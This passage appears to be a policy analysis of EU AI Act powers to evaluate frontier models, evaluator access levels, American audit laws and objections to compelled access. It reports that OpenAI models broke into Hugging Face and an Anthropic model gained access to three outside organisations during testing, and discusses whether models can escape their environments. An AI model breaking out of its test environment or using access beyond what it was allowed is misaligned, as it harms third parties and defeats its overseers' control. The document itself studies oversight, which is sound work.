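The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Developers can object to an expert but cannot choose one. When the Commission judges experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but they would count against Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and perhaps against METR, which takes no fee but uses free tokens. If the Commission applied these criteria strictly, it might struggle to find experts, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

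#### Article 93: corrective measures

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

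The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The same maximum fine applies whether a developer breaks the Act's safety rules, refuses access, ignores a corrective measure or gives an incomplete answer, even through negligence. Fining incomplete answers could deter omissions like JPMorgan's in the London Whale case. But if a breach would already bring the maximum fine, the developer may have little more to lose by hiding it, unless the Commission fines the concealment separately.

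Articles 91 to 93 don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model or to have inspectors stationed in their offices.

### The first four months

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that the requests went to dozens of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

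By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but they chose what to hand over. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The public does not yet know whether those requests produced better answers.

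On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission had used Article 91 with these two companies but had not yet ordered an evaluation or a corrective measure.

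### Does the Act reach internal tests?

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the two incidents because both happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

If the lawyers are right, a model outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model would also be outside the Commission's power to test, because Article 92 gives access to general-purpose AI models. Europe would have a strong right to examine models after release but could not require testing before deployment. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own staff and never have to give the Commission access.

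Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion covers models before they go on the market, so it would be a poor defence for a developer whose model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped from a test. The duty to notify the Commission during development also suggests that lawmakers did not mean to ignore models until launch, although that duty does not give the Commission a right to test them.

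The exemption therefore seems likely to cover a prototype that never goes on sale, but unlikely to cover a released model that its developer is testing further. The planned investigations may eventually bring the question before the EU's courts.

### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

Private evaluators' role in EU law comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show how they will meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Signatories promise independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Developers still choose their own evaluators, and the Code does not remove the problems this creates.

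The access must be "appropriate", which under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so their own habits help to set the standard. In their January paper on access for testing dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues conclude that signatories probably have to offer black-box access before release, because leading developers appeared to be doing so.

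The Code is more precise about time, with at least 20 working days considered appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### What a precise duty would specify

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that could replace the word "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| | Level 1: black-box | Level 2: grey-box | Level 3: white-box |
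|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Versions from different stages of training, and one without training to refuse harmful requests | Versions the evaluator has trained further on its own data | Versions the evaluator has trained towards a goal it defines |
| Internals | Written reasoning, with safety filters on or off | The probability of each possible next word, and the filters' responses | All internal signals, and the filters themselves |
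| Information | Instructions given to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, and details of its safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

A version without refusal training helps evaluators determine what a model can do. When the finished product declines to explain how to make a toxin, an evaluator with access only to that product cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the information or was trained not to give it. If the model has the information, its safety depends entirely on safeguards that someone may get around.

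Access to a model's output probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A product with millions of users would produce that answer often, but an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

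Information and time make the other kinds of access more useful. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer ran can look for what those tests missed, but designing a new test takes longer than running an old one. As of January, no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. METR has since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it was studying the company's pace of research rather than testing a particular model for dangerous abilities.

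Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide Level 2 safely. They would keep Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and consider Level 3 when the decision to release depends on the result. This is sensible, but someone has to classify each new model, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to call it a minor update.

The contents of the levels in the table are also not fully settled. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but move the model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions from Level 1 to Level 2. If a law required "Level 1 access" without listing what that includes, developers and evaluators would still argue over the same things as before.

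The Commission avoids this problem in its own evaluations because each order must specify the access the Commission wants. Kalkar and colleagues suggest something similar for private evaluators, who would write a plan saying what they needed and why. The body that designates evaluators would check that the request was proportionate. The developer could propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if they disagreed. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that developers would gain less by withholding evidence.

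The duty also has to fall on whoever holds the information. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about an automated system, and could not supply that data completely or on time when the state's auditor asked for it. A right to inspect an employer's hiring software would have the same problem if the software's developer could refuse to explain it.

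### American audit laws

American states have so far done more to regulate evaluators than to require developers to give access to their models. None of the state or federal measures compared by Kalkar and colleagues is described as creating a public fund for evaluations, so developers will probably pay for most evaluations.

| Measure | Who picks the evaluator? | Who pays? | What must the developer show? | Can the developer refuse? |
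|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | Whatever the order specifies, up to the weights | Only by risking a fine and the loss of its European market |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's donors | "Appropriate" access | It can decline to sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | How it assesses catastrophic risks | It can refuse an auditor but not the audit |
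| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an evaluation | Whoever wants an evaluation | Nothing, unless it agrees to an evaluation | Yes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state approves up to five IVOs | Probably the company seeking verification | That its system meets the state's risk standards | Yes |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Probably the developer | That it is reducing catastrophic risks | No, if it is a very large developer |
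| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | CAISI licenses IVOs | Probably the developer | The catastrophic risks of its most advanced models | Depends on the final text |

Of these state laws, only Illinois's compels an audit. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of developers. Since the developer hires the auditor, the independence requirement can hardly rule out the audit fee, and presumably refers to investments and other business. Gujarat's old audit rules had the same weakness, because the audited firms paid their auditors.

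California's law, enacted in September 2026, requires evaluators to show expertise, independence and documented methods before the state designates them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Organizations that want to be IVOs must obtain the designation by 2028, and a companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. These rules may keep out incompetent evaluators, but they don't require an unwilling company to give competent ones access.

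Connecticut's pilot encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence if they are sued. This may attract companies that would otherwise avoid scrutiny, but if companies can choose among the five IVOs, it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient.

Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

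In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring assessments of very large developers every six months. Members introduced it in July 2026, and it had not passed by October. Unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Licensing IVOs through the Commerce Department would limit who could do the assessments, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed IVO unless the law assigned one.

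The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is at an even earlier stage, as a discussion draft published in June. It outlines audits twice a year and would override some state AI laws, possibly including Illinois's. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Developers could then not sue over a harsh report, but IVOs would lose the fear of being sued for a lax one. Reynolds and Francis thought this fear helped keep accountants strict with their biggest clients.

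Access also achieves little if nobody is allowed to act on the results. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill on this subject. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found that a developer's monitoring did not work might have trouble proving that such a risk existed.

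### Objections to compelled access

#### Theft and trade secrets

A developer that opens its model to outsiders gives thieves more people and computers to attack. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, also warn of stolen passwords, accidental leaks and access that continues after a test ends. Google supported their work, and the defence think tank RUSI published it. They did not cover access by government regulators, but many of the same dangers would apply to a regulator's testers.

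An evaluator can learn a developer's secrets without a copy of the weights. For example, it may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the model's output probabilities. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another.

The usual answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and have evaluators work through a restricted connection or in a secure room, using accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such controls. "Secure enclaves", sealed computing environments that keep each side's data hidden from the other, could allow deeper tests. However, they still require everyone to be online at once and need to handle large computations more efficiently.

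Kalkar and colleagues recommend controlled environments that limit what evaluators can copy and keep, modelled on the "data vaults" in the EU's Digital Services Act. A neutral body could run one for several developers, so they wouldn't each have to build their own and none of them would control the test. If the facility stored several companies' weights, a single break-in could expose them all. It would be safer to keep the models on the developers' own machines and have evaluators connect to them from the facility.

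Security experts want a record of everything an evaluator does, but this safeguard conflicts with EU rules that let the Commission order a developer to stop recording its testers. Both aims are reasonable, since the record would help catch a thief but would also reveal the test to the developer. The Commission could resolve the conflict by keeping the record itself, or giving it to a third party, and opening it only if someone suspected a breach.

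Confidentiality rules also protect developers. The Commission and its experts must keep business secrets confidential. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the developer and the designating body would see an evaluator's full report, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. An IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its designation. This plan would protect developers well, but the public would have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, as with METR's redacted report.

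#### Developers in other countries

The leading American developers could in principle ignore the Commission and stop selling in Europe. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion earns a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving would cost it €4 billion a year in sales, while the maximum fine would be €600 million, so it would rather pay the fine than leave. The Commission's power to take the model off the market is therefore a stronger threat than the fine. Neither would matter much to a developer with no European customers.

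The US government is a harder obstacle. An export order like the one in June would presumably block European testers even if the model weights stayed in the US. The EU's larger market gives it more bargaining power than Britain has, but it too would need an agreement with the US government.

#### Candour

Compelled access may also make developers less candid. To reduce this risk, the Act lets the AI Office begin with a discussion and accept binding commitments instead of taking further action. A developer that admits a problem early may be able to settle it without a penalty.

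Voluntary candour has not worked well, which weakens the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to appear cooperative after their models broke into other organisations' systems, yet the AI Office found their voluntary documents inadequate. This is a single episode, and the AI Office may have asked for more than it needed. But a developer can still volunteer information when the overseer has a right of access, and the right lets the overseer demand information if the developer stops volunteering it.
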